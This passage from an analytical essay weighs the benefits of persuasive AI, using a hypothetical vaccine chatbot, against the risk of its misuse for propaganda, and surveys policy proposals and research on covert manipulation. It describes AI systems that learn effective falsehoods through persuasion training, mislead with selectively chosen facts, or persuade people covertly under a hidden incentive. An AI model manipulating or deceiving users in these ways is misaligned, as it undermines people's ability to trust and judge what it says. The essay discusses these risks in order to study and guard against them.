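The added benefit of an interactive system over a single generic message can easily be zero. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes trials in which interactive chats changed attitudes no more than such a message did, and motivational interviewing was often the least effective method. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation had a clear advantage, so the result seems to depend on the message and the subject.

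Every number in this example of a vaccine chatbot is an assumption. Suppose 100,000 hesitant parents use the chatbot, and the share who vaccinate a child is one percentage point higher than if they had read a leaflet. That is 1,000 more vaccinated children. If each vaccination is worth $1,000 in better health, the gain is $1 million. Suppose also that building the chatbot adds a one-in-a-million chance that someone will adapt it for a propaganda campaign that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10,000, which is less than the gain, so the chatbot is worth building.

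| Change to the example | Gain | Expected loss from misuse | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $10,000 | Yes |
| It adds 0.1 percentage points instead of 1 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| It works no better than the leaflet | $0 | $10,000 | No |
| The campaign does $100 billion of damage | $1 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| It raises the probability by one in 1,000 | $1 million | $10 million | No |

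The answer changes if the chatbot is no better than the leaflet, which is a real possibility given the vaccine trials so far. Running costs and any wrong advice would also reduce the gain. A health agency should find out whether its chatbot works better than the leaflet before spending much time estimating misuse.

The rise in probability can also change the answer, and nobody knows it to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand. In this example, the chatbot stops being worthwhile if the rise is more than one in 10,000. It is easier to judge what would make the rise larger or smaller. A chatbot that is just a prompt for a public model adds very little, because a propagandist could write a similar prompt in minutes. Releasing a model trained to persuade would add much more, as would giving a political office access to the chatbot's list of contacts, but the agency can avoid doing either.

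The size of the loss is partly a moral judgement. Living under a government that has illegally stayed in office has no market price, and the harm could last for decades. If the loss were valued at $1 trillion, the original example would only break even. Most of the people who bore that loss would not be the parents who had benefited. An agency unsure how to value such a harm could put more effort into lowering its probability.

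### From one tool to a whole industry

The decision to build a new tool should depend on how much it adds to the risk of misuse, not on the total risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will use AI for a campaign that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million, or 500 times the gain from the vaccine chatbot, but cancelling the chatbot would leave almost all of that risk in place.

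The total is more relevant to a decision about the whole industry. Suppose ten companies sell equally persuasive models, and 300 health chatbots like the one above depend on them. If one company stops selling its model, the propagandist and the health agencies switch to another company's, so almost nothing changes. If all ten stop, the probability of the campaign might fall from 5% to 1%, but not to zero, because propagandists can also work without AI. This would avoid an expected loss of $400 million but lose $300 million in health benefits, so a rule for all ten companies would be worthwhile.

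Safety policies that take rivals' models into account, such as Google DeepMind's, have the same problem. Each company can reasonably conclude that its own release adds little risk, even though the companies together create most of the risk.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. If people could switch to open-weight models they had already downloaded, the probability might fall only to 4%. The rule would then avoid an expected loss of $100 million and still cost $300 million in health benefits. Even for an industry, the benefits should be weighed against only the part of the risk that a restriction would remove. That part equals the total risk only if the misuse could not happen without the industry.

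### Should anyone build persuasive systems?

Evans and colleagues argue that developers should build capable systems and hold them to high standards of accuracy. They say this would not only prevent deception but also make honest chatbots more useful, because people who can't tell true AI statements from false ones have to distrust both. They also think strict rules would have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people, because an AI's freedom to lie matters less than a person's and its statements are easier to monitor. The best objection is that a system can meet these standards and still mislead people with carefully chosen facts, as the CDC's new wording does.

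Others might prefer to forbid training aimed at persuasion. The evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues supports this, since their reward model made open-weight models more persuasive and less accurate. Evans and colleagues do not propose such a ban in their initial recommendations, but they warn that training a system to win clicks or sell products could teach it effective falsehoods without its developers noticing. Existing models would stay persuasive under a ban, but it still seems worthwhile by the weighing rule because it would hinder current health projects so little.

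The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, mainly because of people's rights to listen and to use AI to express themselves. Results from Velez and colleagues also weaken the case for sweeping restrictions, though they do not make the First Amendment argument. Hidden persuasion had little effect in their experiment, and users seldom seek political advice from chatbots. According to company figures they cite, only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 asked for a voting recommendation.

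Evans and colleagues have a strong reply to the comparison with ordinary speech. A human liar can talk to only so many people and may be personally liable, whereas one AI system could tell personalised lies to millions. This justifies stricter rules on fraud, impersonation and hidden sponsors than on honest arguments, which people have a right to hear even from a machine.

A fourth approach is to give people and platforms better defences. The Zurich researchers, whose own accounts had easily gone unnoticed, called for platforms to develop ways of detecting and verifying AI-generated content. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers had people talk to an AI assistant with a hidden incentive and studied how to predict changes in the participants' beliefs. The researchers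 hope this will help auditors detect covert manipulation.

The people most at risk may not use such tools, and some of the tools are dual-use. A model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind can warn an auditor, but Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar model to choose the most persuasive replies. Giving the public the warnings and letting only auditors use the model would be safer.
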